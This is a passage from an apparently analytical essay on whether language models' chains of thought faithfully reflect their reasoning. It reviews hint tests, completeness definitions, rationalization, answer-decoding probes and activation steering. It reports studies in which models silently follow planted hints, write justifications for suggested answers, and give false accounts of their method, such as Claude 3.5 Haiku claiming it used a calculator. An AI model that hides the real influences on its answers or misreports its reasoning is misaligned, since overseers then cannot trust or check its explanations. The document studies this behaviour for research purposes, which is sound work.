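The PrOntoQA scores show why it is useful to measure reliance by degree. Llama and DeepSeek-Coder both answered every question correctly, but errors in the written steps removed about a fifth of Llama's margin and more than four fifths of DeepSeek-Coder's. On GSM8K, all three models depended heavily on their steps, though the estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for Llama of 69 to 122.

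Gemma's score on Dyck-n is hard to interpret. The researchers say they used only examples the model answered correctly, but also report that Gemma's accuracy on this task was 0%.

Gemma's negative score on PrOntoQA means that it became more confident of the correct answer after the researchers damaged its reasoning. Ye and colleagues conclude that it had already computed the answer and that the written steps were a distraction. But they also deleted everything after the damaged step, so the gain might have come from the deletion. Or the errors might have pointed towards the right answer. One error changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and a model that reads "No" might lean towards "False", the correct answer to some questions. Cutting the chain at the same place without adding an error would test the first explanation, and scoring true and false conclusions separately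 would test the second.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the later steps makes the results for individual steps harder to interpret. A low score at step 6 could mean the model makes little use of that step, or that the first five steps were already enough. The deletion can also inflate a score, because the model has to answer without the rest of its working. A high score at one step therefore does not guarantee that the model relied on that step's content to the same degree in the original run.

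They place the horizon consistently at 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and suggest that the last 15% to 30% of the text contributes almost nothing. Their own results give this little support, since only three of the nine horizons fall in that range and two are at the last step, with nothing after them to remove. The definition also guarantees a horizon for any set of scores, because some step must have the highest average. On GSM8K, the peak at step 5 or 6 of 8 might be where the model tends to write down the final number, which it can then copy.

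A graded score measures dependence on the text more finely than a flip rate, but it still leaves out the hint's direct effect. Suppose the worked example has only two possible answers, so the margin equals the log-odds. With the hint in the prompt, replacing the hint-induced steps with the original ones lowers the probability of the hinted answer from 0.80 to 0.30 and the margin from 1.39 to −0.85. The score is 161, well above the level at which the answer changes, even though the hint alone would have raised the probability of that answer from 0.10 to 0.30.

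## Whether omitting an influence makes the reasoning unfaithful

A hint can change a model's answer partly by changing its written steps, even when those steps never mention the hint. Researchers disagree about whether such steps are unfaithful, because they disagree about whether a faithful explanation must be complete, meaning that it states every influence that materially affected the answer. If it must, omitting a decisive hint makes the steps unfaithful, however much the answer depends on them. Otherwise, the steps may be faithful but incomplete.

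No text can list every influence on an answer, so anyone who requires completeness has to say which omissions count.

### Which omissions matter

Suppose someone asks a model where the keys are, and it answers "The keys are in the drawer". The model used the rule that a plural subject takes "are", but nobody would want its chain of thought to mention this. In other cases, the omission matters. If a multiple-choice question ends in "This animal is an" and only one option begins with a vowel, a model might pick "elephant" because of the "an" but cite trunks and tusks as its reason. That explanation would mislead a teacher who wanted to know whether the model can recognize an elephant.

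An unwritten check can also be trivial or important, depending on the reader's purpose. For example, the rough estimate that System B leaves out matters only to a reader who wants to predict how B handles a large arithmetic error.

Suppose a user writes "I think the answer is B", and a model that would otherwise have said C argues for B without mentioning the user's suggestion. The model is repeating the user's opinion, but the user may take it for a second opinion. This omission matters for almost any purpose, because the user needs to know about the influence to judge how strongly the model's agreement supports B.

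Whether an omission is material therefore depends on what the reader wants to know as well as on how strongly the influence acted. Published definitions draw the line in different places. Barez and colleagues require the text to disclose all critical causal factors, though not every internal operation. Zaman and Srivastava suggest a practical standard, which is enough detail for an observer to reproduce the model's prediction. They point out that a text can meet this standard without mentioning a hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* gives a mathematical definition:

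$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

Here $P$ is the prompt, $C$ is the chain of thought and $A$ is the answer. The left side measures how much more you can learn about the answer from the prompt once you know the chain of thought. A chain fails if, for example, a hint changes the answer while the chain stays nearly the same.

But a chain can meet this condition without naming the hint. If the user's suggestion leads the model to write an argument that ends "so the answer is B", the chain already determines the answer, and knowing about the suggestion doesn't help predict it. The same is true of System C, which chose its numbers to match a note and then added them up. Both chains meet the mathematical definition of completeness but not the definition Barez and colleagues use.

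### What hint tests found

A hint test checks whether a model's explanation omits one particular influence, which the tester has planted. In the 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, that influence was the order of the answer options. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in the favoured position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations justified whichever option they had picked and did not mention the order.

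Anthropic ran its 2025 experiment on two models trained to reason at length before answering. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. For more troubling hints, including one that claimed to come from unauthorized access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Anthropic cautioned that the models may not have needed a chain of thought for these questions, and that harder tasks might make it difficult for them to leave out their real reasons. In the experiment, though, they tended to mention hints less often on the harder questions.

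Newer acknowledgement rates are higher and vary a lot. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with six types of hint. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that DeepSeek's model may have changed, and that the new study counted more kinds of statement as acknowledgement.

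The acknowledgment rate also depended on the type of hint. It was 79.4% for hints from unauthorized access, but only 35.5% for claims that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

The rates also depend on the method used to classify the chains. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three automated methods on the same chains and found overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by another. For hints attributed to a professor, the rate was 97.3% with a procedure that accepted any phrase like "the professor believes", and 53.9% with a judge model that had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Many chains probably repeated the professor's opinion but left out its effect on the answer.

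Whether a model appears to omit an influence also depends on which text you read. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used words related to the hint in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its final responses, so someone who saw only the response would miss an influence that the chain of thought had mentioned.

### Chains that fail one test and pass another

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests do not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A model's computation is spread across many parts that work in parallel, so any description of it in sentences has to compress it and leave things out. In their own hint tests on three small models, a judge model detected no acknowledgement of the hint in about 80% or more of cases for every model, question set and type of hint.

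They then gave the flagged chains two more tests. In their version of the filler tokens test, they replaced the whole chain with three dots, and the chain passed if the answer changed. The other was the unlearning test, which a chain passes if unlearning any one step changes the answer. These are some of the results for the professor hint:

| Model and questions | Chains without acknowledgement | Of these, passed filler test | Of these, passed unlearning test |
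|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, ARC-Easy | 1,181 of 1,427 | 531 of 1,181 (45%) | 239 of 711 (34%) |
| Gemma 3 4B, StrategyQA | 83 of 102 | 0 of 83 (0%) | 0 of 83 (0%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Easy | 158 of 161 | 61 of 158 (39%) | 54 of 83 (65%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, StrategyQA | 68 of 72 | 12 of 68 (18%) | 47 of 56 (84%) |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Easy | 318 of 345 | 44 of 78 (56%) | 25 of 28 (89%) |
| Llama 3 8B, StrategyQA | 150 of 152 | 2 of 16 (13%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |

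The totals in the last two columns are smaller where some chains were ineligible for the test. For Llama 3 8B, this was largely because the hint had led the model to write empty or meaningless chains. An empty chain counts as an omission in the hint test, even though it contains no reasoning that could be unfaithful.

The filler results support part of the argument. In the cases that passed, the professor's hint was still in the prompt, but the model stopped giving the hinted answer when filler replaced its reasoning. The reasoning must have helped produce that answer, even though it didn't mention the hint. However, System C would also pass this test, so we can't tell from the result whether the omission was harmless.

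The unlearning results are weaker evidence. A chain passes if unlearning any one step changes the answer, so longer chains have more chances to pass. If each step in a five-step chain had a 10% chance of changing the answer by accident, 41% of such chains would pass by accident. The pass rate also depends on how much the tester alters the model's parameters. When Zaman and Srivastava calibrated the test for Gemma 3 4B on OpenbookQA, one increase in the learning rate, which controls the size of each alteration, raised the pass rate from 43% to 83%. It also lowered the share of answers to other questions that stayed the same from 99% to 88%.

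The unlearning test also excludes cases in which writing a chain changes the answer, so in every case it covered here, the hint could lead the model to the hinted answer without any written reasoning. The filler test, by contrast, passes a chain when removing the reasoning changes the answer, so the two tests probably pass mostly different chains.

The judge that flagged the chains was also unreliable. It agreed with human labels on 80 of 100 chains, but the other reported error rates imply that the humans found about 16 acknowledgements and the judge about 14, with only five in common. A judge that always answered "no acknowledgement" would have agreed with the humans on about 84 chains. Both counts give a similar overall rate of omissions, so the judge's errors mainly affect the labels of individual chains. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated the two follow-up tests on chains that contained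 no hint-related words, the results were similar.

### Sampling until the model mentions the hint

A model that leaves out a hint in one attempt may mention it in the next. If omissions come from compression, Zaman and Srivastava reason, then more attempts should turn up a chain that mentions the hint, whereas if the model is truly unfaithful they should not. They had each model answer every question 128 times. For a given question, let $n$ be the number of chains that led to the hinted answer and $c$ the number of those that acknowledged the hint. Then

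$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

is the chance that at least one of $k$ chains, drawn at random from the $n$, acknowledges the hint. They average this over the questions.

With the professor hint and $k = 16$, the average was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B but below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With the other two types of hint, the average barely rose as $k$ increased. Qwen3-32B, a larger model trained for reasoning, improved with all three types on StrategyQA, though it improved most with the professor hint.

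Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But the score has to rise with $k$ whenever some chains acknowledge the hint and others don't. If 10 out of 100 chains acknowledge it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.84, although the model leaves the hint out in the other 90.

They argue that the measure doesn't just cherry-pick good samples. If acknowledgement were a matter of luck, the score should grow similarly with more samples for every type of hint, but it stayed nearly flat for two of them. However, a very low rate of acknowledgement would also give a flat curve. If a model acknowledged a hint once in 1,000 attempts, faithful@16 would be only about 0.016. The different curves may therefore just reflect different rates of acknowledgement.

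The paper's abstract also suggests that tight token limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness. The experiment didn't test this, because it gave the models more attempts rather than more tokens per attempt. Zaman and Srivastava didn't raise the limit because, they argue, a model may stop early anyway.

A high faithful@16 shows that a model can mention the hint, and someone investigating the model could use repeated sampling to discover influences. But someone relying on an answer usually has only one chain of thought to read. If that chain leaves out the professor, it is incomplete even if one of the 15 others mentions him.

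### The comparison with human explanations

The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that people have become too dismissive of written reasoning. Human decisions depend on more factors than anyone could write down, and we don't expect people's explanations to include them all, so it is unclear why we should expect this of language models. The post also compares reading a chain of thought with studying a model's internal features. When researchers switch off a feature, another part of the model sometimes compensates, but researchers don't conclude that studying features is pointless.

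This argument is convincing for grammar rules and thousands of other small influences, but less so for the user's suggestion. Patients would object if a doctor recommended a drug for sound medical reasons but didn't mention a payment from the manufacturer, even if the payment was only one factor among many. People tolerate gaps in human explanations because they assume the explanations include the important factors.

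The post originally said that Turpin and colleagues had kept the chains of thought roughly constant while the answers varied. Its author later withdrew this description but stood by the general conclusion. The models in that experiment wrote new arguments for the favoured option, and in each case the new argument could have determined the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the text left out why the model was arguing for that option, but not that the model reached its answer independently of the text.

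### Why Barez and colleagues require completeness

Barez and colleagues sort known failures by which of their four requirements (causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness) each one violates:

| Failure | Example | Requirements violated | Their verdict on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalizing a biased choice | The model argues for an option it picked because of its position | Relevance, dependence, completeness | Actively misleading |
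| Correcting an error silently | The model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses 13 | Relevance, completeness, soundness | Partly useful |
| Using an unwritten shortcut | The model relies partly on a memorized result while writing out a calculation | Completeness | Useful if validated |

A chain of thought can be causal and still incomplete. Barez and colleagues call a chain "causal" if its steps correspond to activations that affect later steps and the answer. Suppose a model adds two numbers in writing but also takes an unwritten shortcut by recalling their sum from memory. Each written step may measurably affect the answer, but the recall doesn't appear in the text. A causal chain is therefore only partly transparent, since the reader knows that the written steps contributed to the answer but not what else did.

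They describe such a text as "lossy, not false". That description is right if the model did both calculations, but it doesn't fit one of their own examples, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition it had apparently not used.

They answer Zaman and Srivastava directly in a single sentence, granting that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but saying that any notable degree of it remains a dangerous risk. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Zaman and Srivastava deny that an omission by itself proves any unfaithfulness.

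Barez and colleagues give a better reason for requiring complete reasoning, which is that people can use it to understand or predict a model's behaviour. Someone who reads the argument for B without knowing about the user's suggestion will expect the model to argue for B with everyone, but it might argue for C with a user who suggests C. An incomplete account can therefore lead to wrong predictions even if the model used every sentence in it.

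They also answer the objection that faithfulness is too strict a standard because people rationalize too. In important matters, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas users of language models often rely on the written reasoning alone. Training can also teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to hide its objectives. Researchers can examine a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts. These are good reasons to expect more of models than of people, but they don't determine which omissions are material.

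### How the definition changes a pass

Suppose the argument for B passes a test because inserting a mistake into it changes the model's answer. If "faithful" means that the model used the steps in the text, passing is direct evidence of faithfulness, though the usual doubts about what the edit disturbed still apply. Zaman and Srivastava could then call the argument faithful but incomplete.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* requires both necessity, meaning that the answer depends causally on the text, and completeness. Passing the test is mainly evidence of necessity, and the paper notes that a necessary chain can still omit relevant information from the prompt. To check for such an omission, the tester would have to keep the argument fixed and see whether removing the user's suggestion changes the answer. The argument might well pass this second test too, since it ends by stating B.

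Under Barez and colleagues' definition, the argument is unfaithful whatever the result of either test, because it omits the suggestion that decided the answer. A hint test would detect this omission, but passing one shows only that the chain mentioned the planted hint. Barez and colleagues warn that a high rate of mentions does not guarantee that the text includes every other important factor. No number of passes can therefore certify a chain as faithful in their sense unless the tester has independent reason to think that the list of possible influences is complete.

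The same chain of thought can thus count as faithful in one study and unfaithful in another, even if the researchers agree about everything the model did. They could avoid much of this confusion by reporting separately whether changing the text changed the answer and which influences the text mentioned.

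## Rationalizations that still change the answer

A researcher could report whether an answer depends on the text and which influences the text mentions, and still not know why the model wrote the text. Premise 5 rules out post-hoc rationalizations, which *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines as steps that a model constructs afterward to justify an answer that was already determined.

Researchers often try to detect rationalizations by checking whether the reasoning affects the answer, on the theory that nothing a model writes after settling on an answer will change it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) describes a typical assumption, that reasoning is more likely to be post-hoc if the model gives the same answer without it. Conversely, *RFEval* inserts contrary reasoning and takes a change in the model's position as a sign that the stated reasons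 determine the answer rather than being added afterwards to justify it.

A rationalization can still affect the answer, as it did for System C, which chose its numbers to match a note and then added them up.

### Where the steps come from and what they do

Whether the model had settled on its answer before writing the steps is a separate question from whether its final answer depends on them. All four combinations are possible:

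| | The final answer depends on the steps | The final answer does not depend on the steps |
|---|---|---|
| The model had not settled on an answer | It works out 47 × 6 in writing and reads off the total | It writes "Let me think about this carefully" and uses the extra tokens to calculate internally |
| The model had settled on an answer | It picks the option a user suggested, writes an argument for it, and answers by reading the argument | It recalls at once that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and would say so whatever it had written |

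Editing a model's reasoning steps tests whether its answer depends on them, but not whether the model wrote them to justify an answer the user suggested. Treating a pass as evidence against rationalization assumes that steps written for that purpose never affect the final answer.

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) reports cases close to rationalizations that still change the answer. The researchers planted a cue in the question and tracked the model's confidence in the cued answer as it wrote. When the cue changed the answer but the model never mentioned the cue, they expected confidence to start high and stay flat. They found this pattern in models trained directly for reasoning. In two smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model, however, the written steps often guided the model towards the cued answer. These models had probably not fully settled on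 the answer beforehand.

The same paper points out that text can describe a model's reasoning accurately without influencing the answer. For instance, a model might calculate 240 + 42 internally, write down the sum, and never use the written sum to produce its answer. Editing that sum would not change the answer, so the model would fail the test.

### The prejudiced judge

Suppose a judge sees the defendant in a burglary case and, out of prejudice, immediately decides he is guilty. The judge then writes an opinion to justify a conviction, citing a footprint and a witness and leaving out all the evidence against it. By the day of the ruling he has forgotten the details of the case, so he reads his opinion and bases his ruling on it.

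A judge decides to convict a defendant because he dislikes him, then writes an opinion that cites a matching footprint and a witness's identification. The night before the ruling, a tester changes the opinion to say that the footprint didn't match and the witness picked out someone else. The judge reads the altered opinion and acquits. The original opinion passes the test because the ruling depended on it, but it leaves out why the judge decided to convict. If he had liked the defendant, he would have written a different opinion about the same evidence.

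Now compare him with a fair judge who weighs all the evidence, happens to write the same opinion, and also rules by reading it. Let $O$ be the opinion and $R$ the ruling, and let $\mathrm{do}(O = o')$ mean that the tester has replaced the opinion with another text, $o'$. Then for every possible $o'$,

$$P_{\text{fair}}(R \mid \mathrm{do}(O = o')) = P_{\text{prejudiced}}(R \mid \mathrm{do}(O = o'))$$

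The two judges respond identically to any text the tester gives them, so the tester cannot tell them apart by editing the opinion. They differ in how they get from the case to the opinion, so the tester has to change the case and have each judge write a new opinion, as with System C and its note.

The tester could keep the evidence the same and change the defendant, but that works only if the tester already suspects what the judge is prejudiced against. Or the tester could keep the defendant and weaken the evidence. If the judge convicts however weak the evidence becomes, and finds new reasons each time, then something other than the evidence must be deciding the case, even if the tester doesn't know what it is.

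*CASE* (2026) calls a decision process faithful if the instruction influences the final answer only through the written text. The judge could meet this definition, since his prejudice affects the ruling only through the opinion. *CASE* does mention the related problem that forcing the text alone to determine the answer may produce chains that simply reveal the answer. The forum post *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* credits the blogger nostalgebraist with the more general point that a causal path from question to text to answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness.

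If the opinion had been lost, the judge might have looked at the defendant again and convicted him again. In that case, a test that removed the opinion would not change the ruling, but a test that altered it would.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes a case from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model a hard problem and an expected solution, and asked it to double-check. The chain of thought justified the solution, which was wrong. The attribution graph indicated that the model had worked backwards from the solution instead of trying to solve the problem.

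A simplified example shows how such steps could pass a test. Suppose a model has to multiply a number $x$ by 5 but can't calculate $x$, and the user suggests that the answer is 4. The model divides 4 by 5, writes "$x$ is 0.8", and then writes "0.8 × 5 = 4". If a tester changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model would probably answer 3, because it can multiply by 5.

The researchers also gave Haiku the problem without the suggested answer. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but the graph indicated that it had guessed. This is more like its false account of how it added 36 and 59 than like the judge's opinion, because no suggested answer determined what it wrote.

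An attribution graph is direct evidence of where a step came from, but this is a single case in one model. Someone without access to the model's internals could get similar evidence by changing the suggestion and checking whether the steps change to fit it.

### Decoding the answer before the reasoning begins

*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) examined whether models settle on answers without a suggestion. The researchers gave five open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, two-option questions of four types, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism or whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The prompt ended in "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, before the model had written anything.

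They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no":

$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

They then used a probe, which scored new questions by how closely their activations aligned with $\mathbf{w}$. The probe's accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a random question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than a random one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5. The probes reached at least 0.988 for every model on anachronisms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning generally helped most. The models therefore probably did more of the deduction while writing.

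The researchers also replaced the chain of thought in 50 correct responses per model and task. In one version, they put an ellipsis in its place. In the other, GPT-5 made small changes to the chain so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. These are the results for anachronisms:

| Model | Probe AUC | Answers changed by an ellipsis | Answers changed by contrary reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
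| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 4% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 14% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 10% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 6% | 78% |

These models behaved much like the judge, who would convict without his opinion but acquit after reading an altered one. The probe could predict Qwen 2.5 7B's answers almost perfectly before the model wrote anything, and the model rarely needed its reasoning. Yet 78% of its chains would have passed a test that checks whether inserting contrary reasoning changes the answer. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed before the chain of thought but "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can override them. The pattern was weaker on social questions, where contrary reasoning changed only 10% to 38% of answers.

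To check whether the direction $\mathbf{w}$ has any effect on the answer, the researchers took questions that the models had answered correctly and pushed the activations towards the wrong answer. At every token $t$ after the prompt, they added a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \alpha\mathbf{w}$$

Pushing along $\mathbf{w}$ reportedly changed the answer in over half of cases. Pushes of the same size in random directions also changed many answers, as one would expect if a strong push disrupts the model so much that it guesses between two options. But pushing along $\mathbf{w}$ was more effective in every comparison.

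GPT-5-mini then classified the reasoning that had led to wrong answers. In a sample of 200 chains that the researchers used to check its consistency, its first set of labels was as follows:

| Label | Are all the premises true? | Does the conclusion follow? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | No | Yes | 23.5% |
| Non-entailment | Yes | No | 20% |
| Hallucination | No | No | 54% |
| Sound reasoning | Yes | Yes | 2.5% |

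In an example of confabulation, the question said Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament. The model wrote that this meant Ada had finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada might have come first. In an example of non-entailment, the model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

Confabulation is most like the judge's opinion, because the model was already being pushed towards an answer when it wrote the false premise supporting it. Correcting the premise might well have changed the answer, but the researchers did not try this. Non-entailment is different, because the answer contradicts the written steps.

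The percentages are rough because the sample mixes models, tasks and strengths of push, and GPT-5-mini gave the same label the second time in only 81.5% of cases. Hallucination was the most common label and became more common as the push got stronger, so many of the changed answers may have come from damaged reasoning rather than from a rationalization. The push also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it could have affected the answer directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have altered a decision the model had made before writing.

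### How strong leanings affect the steps

A model can also lean towards an answer without having settled on it. Wan and colleagues measured such leanings in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B by having them answer multiple-choice questions directly. They call the resulting probabilities the model's belief, and measure its strength by the normalized entropy over the $n$ options:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i \ln P_i$$

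This is 1 if all options are equally likely and 0 if the model is certain of one. With 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others, it is 0.12.

If $Q$ is the question, $B$ the belief, $R$ the written reasoning and $A$ the answer, then

$$P(A, R \mid Q, B) = P(R \mid Q, B) \times P(A \mid Q, R, B)$$

The belief can affect both which steps the model writes and how it uses them. Rationalization is about the belief's effect on which steps the model writes, but editing the steps and looking at the answer only tests how the model uses them.

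The researchers examined the first factor mainly in Mistral on common-sense questions. When its belief was strong, it wrote less, mostly explained the answer it supported, and gave fewer reasons to reject the other options. Its reasoning was also more likely to support the answer it had given directly. The judge would write like this, but so would someone who knew the answer to an easy question, so these correlations can't establish that the belief distorted the reasoning.

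For the second factor, the researchers gave Mistral reasoning that OLMo had written, and vice versa, choosing cases where the reasoning supported an answer the model reading it did not favour. When that model's belief was strong, it followed the reasoning in 38% to 51% of cases, compared with 57% to 83% when its belief was weak. Strong beliefs made the models less responsive to the reasoning, but they still often followed it.

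Wan and colleagues also found that models mostly departed from their written reasoning when their beliefs were weak, and mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when their beliefs were strong. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't follow its written reasoning.

### Text that continues after the answer

Other evidence supports the common assumption that post-hoc text doesn't affect the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. After each written step, they estimated the probability of the right answer using the logit lens, a method that translates a layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. They counted the model as committed if the probability was above 0.3, then checked whether the right answer had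 appeared in the text so far. The two measures agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps.

The researchers sorted the disagreements with five detectors, which recorded 168,302 events. The largest category, at 58.0%, was what they call confabulated steps, in which the model keeps writing but the probability of the right answer hardly changes. Cox and colleagues use the word differently, and here it does not imply that the steps are false. In one example, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave its answer a probability above 0.8 from the first step, then wrote more than 30 further steps.

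To test whether such steps affect the answer, Li and colleagues replaced one confabulated step in each of 1,733 chains with text from another chain. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Replacing a nearby step lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and replacing a random one lowered it by 2.1. These results suggest that much of the late text in a chain doesn't affect the answer, and a faithfulness test that edits such text would rightly return a fail.

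However, the 58.0% figure is not a good estimate of how much text follows a settled answer, because the probability refers to the right answer, which may not be the one the model is heading towards. If a model mentions the right option only to reject it, the text check counts that option as reached, while its probability may stay near zero throughout. Under the published criterion, every later step then counts as confabulated, although the model never committed to the right answer.

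Another figure raises the same doubt. Only about 15% of confabulated steps came from runs with a clear early commitment, meaning that the measure showed the model reaching the answer two or more steps before the text stated it. Li and colleagues infer that confabulated steps are not just a by-product of early commitment. Some of the other 85% may come from runs in which the text never stated the right answer, so there was no gap to measure.

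The researchers also checked 1,704 confabulated steps and found that the committed answer changed in none of them. But the detector selects steps in which the probability changes by less than 0.02, so this result was almost guaranteed. The detectors also overlap, so a single step can count as several events.

The logit lens can also miss an answer the model has already worked out. In one mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-14B derived a minimum of 16 from an inequality while the lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00. The probability rose to 1.00 only at the next step, when the model wrote that the minimum was 16.

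The replacement test avoids some of these problems because it measures an effect on the answer, but that effect varies widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, the logic problems with invented categories, and raised it by 9.7 points on a task that involves tracking shuffled objects. In a related test, the researchers cut the chain at either a confabulated step or a nearby one. Cutting at the confabulated step gave better accuracy on four of the seven question sets, but made no reliable difference on hard mathematics, hard science or PrOntoQA. Text that seems to have no effect on the answer may therefore still matter on tasks that need more calculation.

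### A settled answer or a first guess

An early answer that a probe can detect may be only a guess that the model could still revise. A doctor might suspect appendicitis as soon as she sees a patient, order tests, and diagnose appendicitis when they come back positive. If her first impressions are usually right, they will predict her diagnoses very well, but the diagnoses still depend on the tests. A probe could be just as accurate for her as for the prejudiced judge, so its accuracy alone does not show that premise 5 is false.

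*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives a possible example of a revised guess. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. Driving is the only sensible answer because the car has to be there. In 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no recommendation in the other 6. In one chain of thought, it mentioned that the car might already be near the car wash, without ever determining the car's location.

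Jo examined 22 of these runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs where the model recommended walking, and in 5 of the 6 where it recommended driving. On unrelated prompts, the oracle answered "walk" only 17% of the time. Since 9 of the 10 recommendations to drive came after extended reasoning, Jo suggests that walking is the model's default guess and that reasoning occasionally overrides it late.

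But the oracle answered "walk" about equally often whichever recommendation followed, so it may not have detected a decision. Its answers may have reflected only that people usually walk 100 metres. They also depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the activations came from the recommendation to walk itself, the oracle's answer was "walk" in 11 of 16 runs if asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 if asked what answer the model would give. Jo calls these results preliminary.

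Models trained for reasoning may be more likely to revise an answer as they reason. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, the probes were considerably less accurate on every task except anachronisms. Even on anachronisms, pushing the activations towards the other answer had little more effect than a random push. The researchers suggest that such models work out more of the answer in the chain of thought.

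A model that would change its answer if someone else altered its reasoning may still be like the prejudiced judge, who did the same. The doctor differs from the judge because her own tests could have turned out negative, and she would then have changed her mind. The tester therefore needs to know whether the model would write steps that contradict its early answer when the facts do.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied models that switch to a hinted answer and write a justification without mentioning the hint. They trained probes on activations from before the model had written anything, and the probes could predict this motivated reasoning. This is some evidence that, in such cases, something present before the first written step already makes a rationalization more likely.

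A more direct test would be to push the activations towards a wrong answer just before the reasoning begins, then stop pushing while the model writes. If the model worked through the facts and returned to the right answer, the early answer was a guess. If it invented a premise to support the wrong answer, as in the golf example, the early answer had shaped the reasoning. The experiment by Cox and colleagues could not distinguish these possibilities because the push continued while the model wrote.

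## Why a failed test tells more than a passed one

Tests that edit a model's written steps assume that if the model got its answer from those steps, changing one of them should change the answer. A model whose answer doesn't depend on its steps will normally fail. But a model that chose its steps to fit a hint can pass, just like a model that worked out the answer in writing. Paraphrasing tests use the same logic, except that the answer should stay the same.

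If the predicted response does not appear, the model did not get its answer from the steps. If it does appear, that alone does not show that the model used the steps, because it might have responded the same way after getting its answer by some other means. Similarly, if it rained last night, the street is wet. A dry street shows that it didn't rain, but a wet street doesn't show that it did, because a street cleaner might have wet it.

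Karl Popper made this asymmetry central to his philosophy of science in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Popper concluded that scientists should look for observations that could refute their theories, and that passing a test counts in a theory's favor only if the theory could easily have failed it.

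Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, later made this last idea more precise. In her account, a claim passes a severe test if the result fits the claim and would probably have fit less well if the claim were false. A spell checker that accepts every string of letters will accept a perfectly spelled essay, but its approval is not evidence that the essay is spelled correctly.

A test's severity depends on how the claim might be false. In the 47 × 6 example, changing 42 to 48 is a severe test of whether the written steps affect the answer, because System D, which ignores its steps, was certain to fail. The same change is not a severe test of whether the steps are the real reasoning, because System C, which chose its steps to match a note, was certain to pass.

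### Why a failure is not a strict refutation

In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself. The prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the conditions, and any of these may be wrong. For a faithfulness test, let $F$ be the claim that the model got its answer from the written steps, $A_1$ to $A_n$ the other assumptions, and $R$ the predicted response. Then

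$$(F \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow R$$

If $R$ does not appear, at least one of the claims on the left is false, but it need not be $F$.

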